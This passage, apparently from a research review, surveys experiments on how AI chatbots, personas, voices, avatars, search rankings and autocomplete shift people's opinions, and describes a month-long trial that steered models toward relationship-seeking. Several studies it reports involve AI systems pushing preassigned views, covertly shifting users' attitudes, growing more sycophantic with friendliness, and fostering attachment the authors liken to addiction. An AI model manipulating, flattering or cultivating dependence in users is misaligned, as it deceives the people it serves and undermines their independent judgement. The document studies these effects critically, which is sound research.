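The tailoring result may depend on what the assistant tailors. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 American investors rank three anonymous pharmaceutical companies, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and then rank them again. They independently varied whether the AI matched its style to the participant's personality and whether it framed its arguments around the participant's circumstances and values. The AI drew on the same evidence in every condition.

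Matching the style did not reliably change decisions. Framing the arguments around the person raised the share of people who revised their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. It also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, interval 1.23 to 3.38). People who got these arguments said the AI had influenced them more, but their ratings of its trustworthiness, likeability and intelligence were not detectably higher.

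The tailored assistant in the flood experiment explained the budget through unrelated analogies, whereas Rahman and colleagues' AI connected its case to what investors wanted from their money. Ada could compare wages to baking, which would probably add little, or explain how a higher minimum wage would affect a café with three employees, which would give the owner a new reason. If this explanation is right, an assistant's memory matters mainly because it helps the assistant choose arguments. An impersonal page with the same information about the user could present the same arguments.

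But investors have practical goals that an AI can address, and political opinions may respond less. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, information about the user made little difference. The style result is also weak evidence of no effect, because participants noticed the matching only slightly and the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.37 standard deviations or more.

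### Sounding like an expert

A persona can also make an assistant sound more or less authoritative. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people in Britain and the European Union chatted for three minutes with "Alex", a GPT-4o chatbot that asked for donations to a fictional wildlife charity. Alex had one of eight personalities, each optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

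The amounts raised did not differ significantly between the eight personalities (p = 0.07). The pessimistic versions raised slightly more than the optimistic ones, but that difference was borderline significant. Personality had a clearer effect on people's impressions; for example, they found the pessimistic versions less trustworthy and less competent. Their moods also differed noticeably between the eight personalities.

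The authoritative Alex made statements, asked no questions and used "we" more than "I". The submissive Alex sounded hesitant and apologetic, and often said "I". The difference had no detectable effect on donations or on how competent Alex seemed, though people thought the submissive versions had slightly better intentions.

Many people may not have noticed how authoritative Alex was. In a separate check with 193 people, only 59% correctly judged this trait. When Alex was both optimistic and submissive, fewer than a quarter recognised it as submissive, perhaps because cheerfulness sounds confident. The experiment therefore tells us little about an assistant that clearly sounds like an expert. The instructions meant to make Alex sound authoritative also told it to avoid "I" and "me", which suggests that sounding authoritative can conflict with sounding like an individual person.

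The rational versions seemed 0.36 points more competent than the emotional ones but did not raise detectably more money. This comparison changed the arguments along with the speaker, because the rational versions used statistics and the emotional ones told personal stories. The arguments also differed between the pessimistic versions, which talked about loss and death, and the optimistic ones, which talked about success. Of the three traits, authority came closest to changing only the speaker's manner.

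The experiment also illustrates why researchers can't infer influence from a correlation between trusting an assistant and following it. Participants gave €0.97 more on average for each extra point they gave Alex on trust, and a further €0.92 for each extra point on competence. The pessimistic versions scored 0.22 points lower on trust and 0.37 lower on competence. If those ratings drove donations, the pessimistic versions should have raised about €0.55 less per person, but if anything they raised more. Generous people may judge a charity's chatbot more kindly, which would link high ratings to large gifts even if neither caused the other. Genç and colleagues also suggest that the pessimistic versions made people feel worse, and that this may have made them more willing to give.

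### Voices

In the largest of these experiments, Busby and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2026) had an AI hold live political phone calls with about 4,300 American adults. Participants first answered three questions about government spending on national defence and three about aid to the poor (Dolan, 2026, *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*). The researchers then randomly assigned them one of the two issues and a caller with a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. The AI used the same prompt with both voices.

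Many earlier studies had found women less persuasive than men in politics, but listeners could have been reacting to the voice itself or to the way the speaker argued. Experiments with human speakers can't easily separate the two, because men and women often differ in their choice of words as well as their voices, and even trained actors struggle to keep such habits constant.

The voice made no meaningful difference overall. If about half the participants heard each voice, the margin of error is roughly 0.06 standard deviations, or 1.5 points on the minimum-wage scale, even without adjusting for earlier opinions, so this experiment could have detected much smaller effects than most of the other experiments could. People changed their views more on defence than on aid to the poor, and women tended to be more open than men to changing their minds.

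An average near zero can hide effects in particular situations. *The Sound of Persuasion*, a summary from the research team's own laboratory, reports that female voices were penalized for taking positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes, while male voices were not. A female voice calling for more military spending might be one example. A persona's apparent identity could therefore matter when its views conflict with what listeners expect such a person to think.

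Both callers sounded like people, so the experiment compares two personas and can't show whether a spoken voice persuades more than plain text. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) covers both formats but doesn't settle this either. For speech, OpenAI measured effects on hypothetical party preferences among more than 3,800 people in American states without a close Senate race. The AI's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and its spoken conversations had 65% of the effect of human ones. A week later, the AI's effects were close to zero (0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for clips). These figures compare an AI speaker with a human one. The model is also old now, and a later AI was more persuasive in text than even champion debaters.

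Voices may matter more when people shop. In *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness* (2024), participants found middle-aged male voices and younger female voices more persuasive than other voices, and were more likely to follow their advice for or against buying a product. Participants described the middle-aged male voices as knowledgeable and experienced, and some found the female voices friendly and soothing. A shopper who knows little about two similar products may have few other reasons to prefer one, whereas most American adults have probably already heard arguments about military spending.

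### Talking avatars

The best evidence for the first view comes from *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), which randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. Four groups each had a spoken conversation about sustainability with a different AI avatar: a beluga whale, the climate activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation.

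Before and after, participants chose between two equally priced products in each of four categories, such as soap and shampoo. One product in each pair had less packaging, and the score is the number of times, from 0 to 4, that a participant chose it.

The text chatbot had no detectable effect compared with no conversation (a difference of 0.002). The unnamed woman raised the score by 0.40 compared with the text chatbot (interval 0.10 to 0.67), equivalent to two in five people each switching one extra product. These two versions had similarly neutral instructions and access to the same facts, so the comparison comes fairly close to changing only the speaker.

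The experiment still changed several things at once. The avatar had a face and a synthetic voice, and people talked to it instead of typing. Since most people speak faster than they type, they may have exchanged more words in the five-minute minimum and so heard more arguments. In that case, the second view could explain part of the gap. Participants also bought nothing, and they could easily guess which products a sustainability avatar would recommend.

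The four avatars did not differ significantly in their effect on product choices, although the celebrity and the whale used different appeals. The Thunberg avatar had the largest estimated advantage over the text chatbot, at 0.60, but differences in how credible people found the speaker explained almost none of this advantage. About two months later, only the group that had talked to the whale still chose significantly more of the low-packaging products than the group that had no conversation. However, only half the original participants returned, and some had talked to their avatar again in the meantime.

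The avatars had less effect on attitudes. Of these, only the whale clearly raised pro-environmental attitudes compared with no conversation, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. It also described damage to its own home, so its message differed as well as its appearance. For the unnamed woman, the difference from the text chatbot was 0.11 points, and the interval included zero.

No avatar detectably changed support for climate policies, willingness to share climate information or the proportion of a bonus that people pledged to a climate cause. But the avatars could still have had a sizeable effect, because with about 95 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, or 10 points on the minimum-wage scale. Many AI conversations that persuaded people on political issues had a total effect no larger than that.

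## Chat compared with written text, search results and autocomplete

Even without talking to Ada, the café owner might change her mind about the minimum wage because of the order of links on a search page or the words an email program suggests while she types. If such tools move political opinion about as much as chatbots do, a large effect from Ada is not evidence that Ada's persona matters. Researchers have measured the influence of several impersonal tools, in some cases comparing them directly with a chatbot.

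### Ranked search results

A search page influences people through its ranking. If the forecast of job losses comes first and the study that found few losses comes last, the owner may read only the forecast. Or she may read both but give the forecast more weight, because people tend to trust higher-ranked results more.

*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants said whom they would vote for before and after using a mock search engine. All of them could open the same pages, but the order of the results favoured one candidate or another. Epstein and Robertson concluded that a slanted order can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more.

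Zweig's *Watching the watchers* shows that this figure depends heavily on how Epstein and Robertson calculated it. In one early test, 34 Americans saw search results that favoured one of two Australian politicians, and her supporters in the group rose from 8 to 22. Another 34 saw results that favoured her opponent, whose supporters rose from 23 to 24. Epstein and Robertson's measure adds the two groups together, so 31 supporters became 46, an increase of 48%. But a search engine can't favour both candidates in the same election, and in this test the slant gained 14 supporters for one candidate and only 1 for the other.

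The most realistic experiment took place in India just before a real election, with three candidates voters already knew. Zweig calculates that the slanted order won over between 2% and 4% of participants, depending on the candidate. The 20% figure came from leaving out people who had moved away from the favoured candidate, and the 80% figure Epstein has often quoted came from a single demographic subgroup. The Indian experiment had no group with a neutral order, so simply reading about the candidates may explain part of the 2% to 4% shift. Zweig still thinks an effect of that size matters in a close election.

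Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, repeated the test on three other topics, with 1,137 Americans who said they had no strong beliefs about them. Participants had up to 15 minutes to browse 30 real web pages. On artificial intelligence, for instance, one group saw the pages ordered from most to least favourable, another saw the reverse order, and a control group saw favourable and unfavourable pages alternate.

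When the topic was artificial intelligence, support for the favoured side rose by 25%, from 124 of 246 people before searching to 155 afterwards, or about 13 percentage points. Participants also rated their opinion on a scale from −5 to +5. Judging from the reported averages, a slanted order moved these ratings about 1 point further than the alternating order did, and about 1.2 points further for fracking. On a scale from 0 to 100 that would be 10 to 12 points, as much as many persuasive chatbots achieve. These are rough estimates from groups of about 130 people, and the screening selected people whose opinions were easy to change.

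In the experiment on artificial intelligence, 38% of those who saw a slanted order noticed the bias. Noticing may not help much, since Epstein and Li report that in one of the 2015 experiments, the few people who noticed the bias moved even further than the rest. They suggest that people have too much faith in computers, which would fit the machine heuristic. But people who study the results more closely may be more likely to notice a slant and also more exposed to it.

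These experiments covered one search each, but people use search engines every day. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, a later study of search results and other online content, found that repeated exposure to material with the same slant produces larger shifts. A tool's influence can therefore accumulate even if it doesn't build a relationship with its users.

### Autocomplete

Autocomplete is even less like a speaker than a search page is, because the user is the only person speaking. Suppose the café owner starts an email to her member of parliament with "A higher minimum wage would", and the program suggests "help families keep up with rising prices". She can accept, change or ignore the words, but she has now considered that argument before thinking of her own.

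*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people start to evaluate and build on the ideas a program shows them instead of searching their memories for ideas. The program influences which thoughts they work on, and the resulting text is in their own voice.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that an AI writing assistant's suggestions can change users' opinions. In the study, 1,506 people were asked to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant whose suggestions argued that it is, some with one whose suggestions argued that it isn't, and some without AI. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people who used an assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote without AI. They were also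 more likely to express the same view in a survey afterwards.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues then studied more political questions, such as whether the death penalty should be legal and whether felons should be able to vote. *Science Advances* published their two experiments in March 2026. The experiments had 2,582 participants in total, and their attitudes converged towards the AI's position, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the researchers measured opinions weeks before the second experiment, which had 1,097 participants. Participants were therefore unlikely to simply repeat their first answers from memory.

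Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift in opinion at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 12 points out of 100. Scientific American reports that opinions moved even among people who used none of the suggested text, so just reading a suggestion can apparently have an effect.

Most participants didn't notice the bias or its effect on them. Explaining the bias to them, whether before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the shift in their opinions, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. By contrast, when DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party, it lost about a quarter of its persuasive effect. This fits the view that people find it harder to resist influence when nobody seems to be arguing with them. But differences between the warnings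 could also explain the results, because DiGiuseppe and Robison's more general note about bias made no difference either.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues also showed some participants similar arguments as a fixed list, which changed opinions less than the suggestions did. So even without a persona, the way a tool presents an argument can affect how persuasive the argument is, perhaps because people think harder about a sentence they are writing.

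### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Two studies reached different conclusions about whether chatbots are more persuasive than campaign videos. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 10,417 Americans. In the first, some people watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Others discussed the issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

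On a five-point scale, the chatbot raised support by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. The reported p-value implies that the immediate difference was less than 2 points on a 0-to-100 scale, so the chatbot and video were equivalent by the standard applied earlier to Ada. In the second experiment, which covered three issues, ordinary 30- to 60-second advertisements did as well as a newer Claude model on one measure and slightly better on another.

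The first experiment also bears directly on personas, because the chatbot told half its users that it was human and the other half that it was an AI. The estimated difference in persuasion was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points out of 100. But both versions had the same warm manner, with instructions to listen actively, acknowledge emotions and build rapport by showing vulnerability.

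Three of the same researchers found a clear advantage for chatbots a few months later, in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. Only the first of that study's two experiments, with 12,988 participants, included a campaign video. Chatbots increased the share of people who supported in-state tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the video. On the minimum wage, chatbots arguing against a rise had an effect of 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement. The second comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers used the result from their 2025 study, reweighted to match the new participants.

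The chatbots in this later study ran on newer models and wrote much more. The median conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot, compared with 258 and 281 in the two earlier experiments. Participants wrote less, 68 words instead of about 90 to 100. The chatbot's new instructions were either simply to persuade or to use information, without the advice on rapport. So chatbots pulled ahead when they supplied more text and had no instructions to be warm, but this is only suggestive because the models changed at the same time.

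A persona is unlikely to explain why the chatbots were more persuasive than the video, because the video was more human-like. It had a real person's face and voice, while the chatbots used only text.

Researchers measured all these effects in people they had already induced to watch or chat, whereas a campaign has to find its audience first. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, but that traditional methods could reach large numbers of people much more easily.

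### The same arguments in a chat and on a page

An advertisement and a chatbot usually make different arguments. Walter (2025) came closer to holding the arguments constant in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*. Walter, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, asked Americans whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants, excluded those who chose the middle of the seven-point scale, and tried to move the others towards the middle.

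Walter randomly assigned 287 people to chat with GPT-4o, 283 to chat with another participant who would earn a $1 bonus for persuading them, and 277 to read a list of arguments. The AI and the human persuaders could use the same list. People moved towards the middle in all three groups, and the differences between the groups were not significant. If anything, the list did best. After adjustments, its readers ended up about 0.13 points closer to the middle than people who had chatted with the AI. This difference is equivalent to about 2 points on a 100-point scale and was of borderline significance. One adjustment was for how much people said they had learned, which may itself depend on the format.

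The study had no untreated group, so some of the movement may be due to chance. Walter had removed everyone who started in the middle, and when people answer a little differently the second time, those at the extremes can only move inwards. That would affect all three groups alike, so it shouldn't change the comparison between them.

People enjoyed the AI chat more than either alternative and felt that it dealt better with their individual concerns, but neither response predicted a change of opinion once Walter took learning and trust into account. People who said they had learned something, or who trusted the source, changed their opinions more. The result on trust could support the view that a persona increases influence, but it is a correlation, and people may come to trust a source because it has convinced them.

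An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests something similar. In it, 811 people discussed American support for Ukraine with one of two chatbots. One argued for a middle position, and the other had instructions to make people feel validated in their opinions. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more, trusted it more and felt that it addressed their concerns better. But those who talked to the arguing chatbot moved 0.39 points further towards the middle of a seven-point scale, and the difference was still significant a month later. This shows that a chatbot can change people's opinions even when they like and trust it less than another chatbot. It doesn't show that warmth is useless for persuasion, because the validating chatbot wasn't trying to change anyone's mind.

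Argyle and colleagues separated conversation from tailoring in two experiments in May 2024, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on politics in schools. GPT-4 argued against each person's position in one of four ways:

- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's background and views
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it asked questions and helped people find their own reasons to reconsider

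Control groups received a message or had a conversation not meant to affect their views on the issue. The first three methods all moved opinions by similar amounts, roughly 2.5 to 4 points out of 100. To check that the methods differed in form, not content, the researchers had another model summarise the main argument each person received. The summaries overlapped strongly between conditions.

The motivational interview was often the least effective method and had no detectable effect on immigration opinions. It was the most attentive of the four methods, but it gave people no new information. This is evidence against the idea that people change their political views mainly because a chatbot listens to them.

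Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points, so they might have missed a persona effect the size of the one in the invented experiment with Ada. They also suggest that where conversation does persuade people better, the reason may be social cues rather than the extra thought it provokes, which leaves room for the persona view. Their chats were short, and the AI had no particular identity.

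### Chatbots against search engines

The café owner is choosing between asking an assistant and searching for herself, which none of these comparisons tests. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, tested that choice in Britain. They estimate that 13% of eligible voters there had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the 2024 election.

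Researchers randomly assigned 1,147 people to look up two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) with either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral). Before and after doing so, participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on all four topics, and with progressive and conservative opinions. The two topics they hadn't looked up served as a control.

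Both tools made people believe true statements more and false ones less, by practically the same amount. Chatbot users needed about 18 minutes and search users about 20. Researching with either tool also moved people's political opinions in a progressive direction by about the same amount. That shift was 0.23 in the units of the researchers' statistical model, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02.

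This is the best available evidence comparing ordinary assistants, with their usual first-person manner, to an impersonal tool, but it is less conclusive than it looks. The 95% interval for the difference in political opinions runs from −0.12 to 0.16, which is wide compared with a total shift of 0.23. For knowledge it runs from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance that differences within 0.05 of zero were negligible, and they treat an interval that contains this whole range as support for equivalence. An equivalence test requires the interval to lie inside the range. The data are consistent with no difference, but also with a moderate one.

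Another 1,711 people used GPT-4o with either standard, persuasive or sycophantic instructions. The persuasive version didn't change belief in true and false statements more than the standard one. However, it argued for a randomly chosen side, so if it pushed some people towards a true statement and others away from it, the effects would largely cancel out in the average.

AI-generated podcasts have human-like voices but can't reply. In *From SERPs to Sound* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), 483 people used a search page and listened to an AI-generated podcast on the same topic, such as gun control or whether obesity is a disease. People who heard the podcast first changed their attitudes more than those who searched first. Everyone used both, so the experiment doesn't show which is more persuasive. Wang and colleagues mention a preliminary study that compared the two directly and found no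 significant difference.

### The effects side by side

The table gives the main effects. The last column converts average changes to a scale from 0 to 100 where that is possible.

| Study | What people used | Comparison | Outcome and scale | Effect | Out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zweig, on the Indian election | Slanted search order | Same people beforehand | Share choosing the favoured candidate | 2 to 4 percentage points | – |
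| Epstein and Li | Slanted search order | Alternating order | Opinion, −5 to +5 | About 1.0 (AI) and 1.2 (fracking) | 10 and 12 |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Biased autocomplete | Writers without biased suggestions | Opinion, 1 to 5 | About 0.5 | 12 |
| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | Chatbot; long video | Unrelated video | Support for immigrants' benefits, 1 to 5 | 0.36; 0.35 | 9; 9 |
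| *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* | Chatbot; short video | Unrelated video | Share supporting in-state tuition | 20.3; 13.5 percentage points | – |
| Argyle and colleagues | Single messages; arguing chatbot | Neutral message or chat | Average of three policy questions | Similar for each | 2.5 to 4 |
| Walter, second experiment | AI chat; human chat; list | Same people beforehand | Distance from the middle, 1 to 7 | No significant difference | – |
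| Luettgau and colleagues | Chatbot; search engine | Topics not researched | Progressive against conservative opinions, model units | Shift of 0.23; difference of 0.02 | – |

Only tools in the same row can safely be compared, because the same study assigned people to them at random. The table doesn't show that autocomplete, at 12 points, is more persuasive than Argyle and colleagues' chatbot, at 4 or less. The search experiments recruited people without strong views, while Argyle's chatbot mostly argued with people who had already taken a side. The issues, models and years also differ. Percentages of people who change sides can't be compared with average shifts either, since a small shift can make many people change sides if they start near the middle.

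The rows do show that tools without a speaker can move political opinions by amounts in the same general range as chatbots. We therefore can't infer much about the effect of Ada's persona from Ada's total effect on the café owner.

### Why a lead for chat is not a lead for the persona

Chat persuades people more than fixed text in some experiments, including the British ones by Hackenburg and colleagues. But a chat with Ada is usually longer than a written page, contains more information and takes more time. Ada can also respond to the owner's objection that she has only three employees, and the chat makes the owner put her own view into words.

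None of this requires a persona. A developer could build a plain text box that takes the owner's objection and returns a list of relevant findings, with no name, greeting or "I". Comparing Ada with that box would test the persona's effect. A comparison with a 200-word text mixes that effect with those of all the other differences, and adjusting for length afterwards doesn't separate them, for the reason Fresh and Shin give. In the autocomplete experiments, an interactive tool had more influence than a fixed list even though neither involved a speaker, which makes the social explanation even less necessary.

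Results where chat has no advantage are more informative. If Ada offers a persona and instant replies but still does no better than a page, the persona probably isn't adding much. This inference can fail, though, if the chat is worse in some other respect. In Walter's experiment, readers saw all ten arguments on the list, while the typical AI chat used only four. If the missing arguments reduced the chatbot's effect by 1.5 points and its manner added 1.5, the two formats would have had the same effect.

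## Whether weeks of contact with a friendly AI add influence

Most experiments on AI and political opinion consist of a single conversation. People who think a persona adds influence can object that these experiments miss the effect of a relationship, because nine minutes is too short to form one. The café owner may have talked to Ada every day for a year before she asks about the minimum wage, and by then she may treat its opinion more like a friend's than a stranger's.

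The objection has some force, because the effect of a single conversation seems mostly to fade. In the contest between AI and expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the AI's effect had gone when they questioned people again months later. Daily use of an assistant could renew the effect before it fades, but so could daily use of a search page. The persona adds influence only if the relationship makes later conversations more persuasive or more frequent.

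Weeks of contact with a friendly AI might add to its influence through attachment or reliance. A user who is attached to the AI would be sad to lose it, and may read its arguments with more goodwill. If she relies on it, she takes her problems to it and acts on what it tells her. Reliance could also add influence by bringing her back more often, so that she reads more of its arguments.

*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides AI influence into deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking. Relationship-seeking is behaviour that builds a bond with the user, such as humour, self-disclosure, simulated emotion and signs of interest.

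### A dial for friendliness

In a month-long study, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*) varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with users. They controlled this with a steering vector, an adjustable change to the model's internal activity.

As a language model processes text, it represents each piece of the text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which the model's successive layers revise. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Researchers add it to the activations at one layer while the model is running:

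$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the original list, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ sets its strength. At $\lambda = 0$ the model behaves as usual. Positive values make it warmer and more sociable, and negative values make it colder and more formal.

Kirk and colleagues found $v$ using almost 16,000 training examples, each with a relationship-seeking and a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. They trained $v$, a list of numbers, so that adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding reply more likely.

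Steering a model to be friendly is more complicated than prompting it, but harder for users to undo. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked the AI mid-conversation to change its manner, for example to "act more like a tool". Prompted models moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point. With a prompted model, many participants might have undone their assigned condition over a month of daily conversations.

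The steering vector that made the AI friendlier also made it readier to agree with people. On tests of sycophancy, the model's average score rose from 36.9% at $\lambda = -1.5$ to 88.6% at $\lambda = 1.5$, a slightly wider range of $\lambda$ than the main trial used. In a political argument, this could either strengthen or weaken the AI's influence, since an agreeable AI may earn goodwill but may also give in when someone objects.

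### The month-long trial

Kirk and colleagues began the main trial with 2,028 British adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and race. Participants talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), to emotional topics or debates about British policy, and to an AI with or without memory of earlier conversations. About nine in ten of those who started the conversations stayed to the end.

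In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again about a month later. Comparing the two trials helps show which effects need repeated contact, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people between them. People in the long trial also answered the final questions just after their last conversation, while people in the short one answered about a month after their only conversation.

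The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (strengths above zero) with the relationship-avoiding ones (below zero). All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| The AI is more like a friend than a tool | +14.48 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.34 |
| How engaging the AI is | +7.40 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.04 |
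| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| How likeable the AI is | +5.44 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.71 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| How helpful the AI is | +0.22 (not significant) |

Friendliness made people see the AI less as a tool and more as a friend. This shift was one of the largest effects in the trial, and it appeared within the first week and then held steady. On average, people still saw even the friendlier versions as closer to a tool than a friend.

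The effects shrink towards the bottom of the table, where the measures are closest to influence. The 95% confidence interval for helpfulness runs from −1.85 to +2.29, which implies a 90% interval from about −1.5 to just under +2. That falls narrowly within the two-point standard applied earlier to Ada, so the friendly and reserved versions count as equally helpful. Although helpfulness differs from credibility, people would probably have rated the friendly AI as more helpful if they had come to think that it knew more or had better judgement.

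Attachment peaked at a moderate friendliness strength of 0.5 and was lower at 1, where the AI may have seemed too emotional. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model behaved like the steered AI at a strength of about 0.28, fairly near the level that produced the most attachment.

The appeal of the friendly versions also faded. In the first session, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the reserved versions, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. People had come to find the friendly AI slightly less engaging and the reserved one more engaging. If personas persuade because people like them, studies of single conversations may overstate their influence, whereas the relationship argument predicts that such studies would understate it.

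By contrast, sadness about the end of the week's conversations, a sign of attachment, grew over the month in every condition, and faster with the friendlier versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Over the month, people also felt less and less understood. Kirk and colleagues interpret these two trends as wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction.

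The study's one behavioural measure of attachment gave weaker evidence. At the end, participants could leave or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% said goodbye. But the relationship-seeking versions didn't get significantly more goodbyes on average than the relationship-avoiding ones, because the coldest AI got an unexpectedly large number.

Memory had less effect than friendliness. It moved people's ratings of the AI 2.98 points towards "friend" but had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it. Even without memory, the friendly versions scored 13.2 points higher than the reserved ones when people rated how much the AI remembered about them. Whether Ada's owner feels that it knows her may depend more on its tone than on its memory.

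### The political result that is missing

About 1,000 of the participants spent the month debating British policy. They chose from 25 current issues, such as health service reforms, and the AI argued for the proposal. They rated their support for the proposal from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation.

Those ratings could show whether a friendly AI persuades people more than a reserved one, and whether any advantage grows as people get to know it. But Kirk and colleagues' main results don't include them, and no later paper seems to have reported them. So although the trial provides strong evidence about attachment, it hasn't yet provided any about political opinion.

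The unreported comparison could be unusually precise. About 800 of the people debating policy had a friendly or reserved version, and each had up to 20 conversations. If changes in support had a standard deviation of 24 points, roughly as in the flood experiment by Yazan and colleagues, and every conversation were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.7 points. In practice it would be larger, because some people are consistently easier to persuade than others. The trial might still detect a persona effect of around 2 points, which most single-conversation experiments are too small to find.

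However, participants could choose different issues on different days, so the ratings may not follow any one opinion through the month. The coldest AI was also a poor stand-in for an impersonal tool, because some people seem to have disliked it. Of those who said goodbye to it, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

Another long study measured political opinion but did not vary the persona. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 770 Italian adults who each had four weekly conversations with one of four language models about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, participants rated how far it had changed their opinion and how much it had felt like talking to a human.

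Researchers could use these data to check whether people who find an AI more human also report larger changes of opinion, and whether that link strengthens over four weeks. A correlation would not show that seeing the AI as human caused the changes, because people who enjoy a conversation may rate it highly on everything. The study also had no group without an AI, and people's own estimates of how much they have changed their minds are less reliable than a comparison of their opinions before and after.

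### Contact, memory and agreement

If relationships with AI add influence, people should become more willing to take an assistant's advice as they get to know it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, found that this willingness increased over five days. The Google DeepMind study analysed 992 people who talked to an AI about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. Some had an AI that was given summaries of their earlier conversations. Others had one that was given their answers to a long survey about their life and personality, and a control group had one with no information about them.

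With each session, people in all three groups felt closer to the AI, thought it more competent and said they were more willing to take its advice. Closeness rose by 0.15 points per session, or about 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth, from an average of around 4. Neither kind of personal information made people feel closer to the AI or made closeness grow faster.

Personalisation made people less willing to take advice at first. After the first session, willingness was 0.34 points lower in the memory group and 0.39 points lower in the survey group than in the control group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI that seems to know someone before they have built any rapport may come across as intrusive. This can't fully explain the memory group's result, because its AI had nothing to remember on the first day. However, that AI already had instructions to personalise its replies,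 which may have been enough to put people off. The survey group later caught up somewhat.

The study also tested behaviour. At the end, the AI suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants decided which to accept. People in the memory group accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group. They accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but that comparison was exploratory, and the researchers didn't correct it for the number of tests they ran.

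These results support part of the relationship argument, since a few days of contact made people more open to an AI's advice. They don't show that a persona was responsible. All three groups talked to chatbots with similar manners, and people might also come to trust a search tool more after using it successfully five times. The study had no search tool for comparison and no group without AI. It also analysed only people who completed all five sessions, which leaves out those who quit because they disliked the experience. Advice on a friendship also differs from an argument about the minimum wage, because people who ask for advice usually want to be told what to do.

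There is better evidence that an AI's behaviour affects where people turn for advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,364 people spent three weeks discussing personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or had no AI. People generally preferred friends and family to AI for advice, but the sycophantic AI narrowed this preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.19 standard deviations, compared with the neutral one. The change appeared early and lasted through the three weeks.

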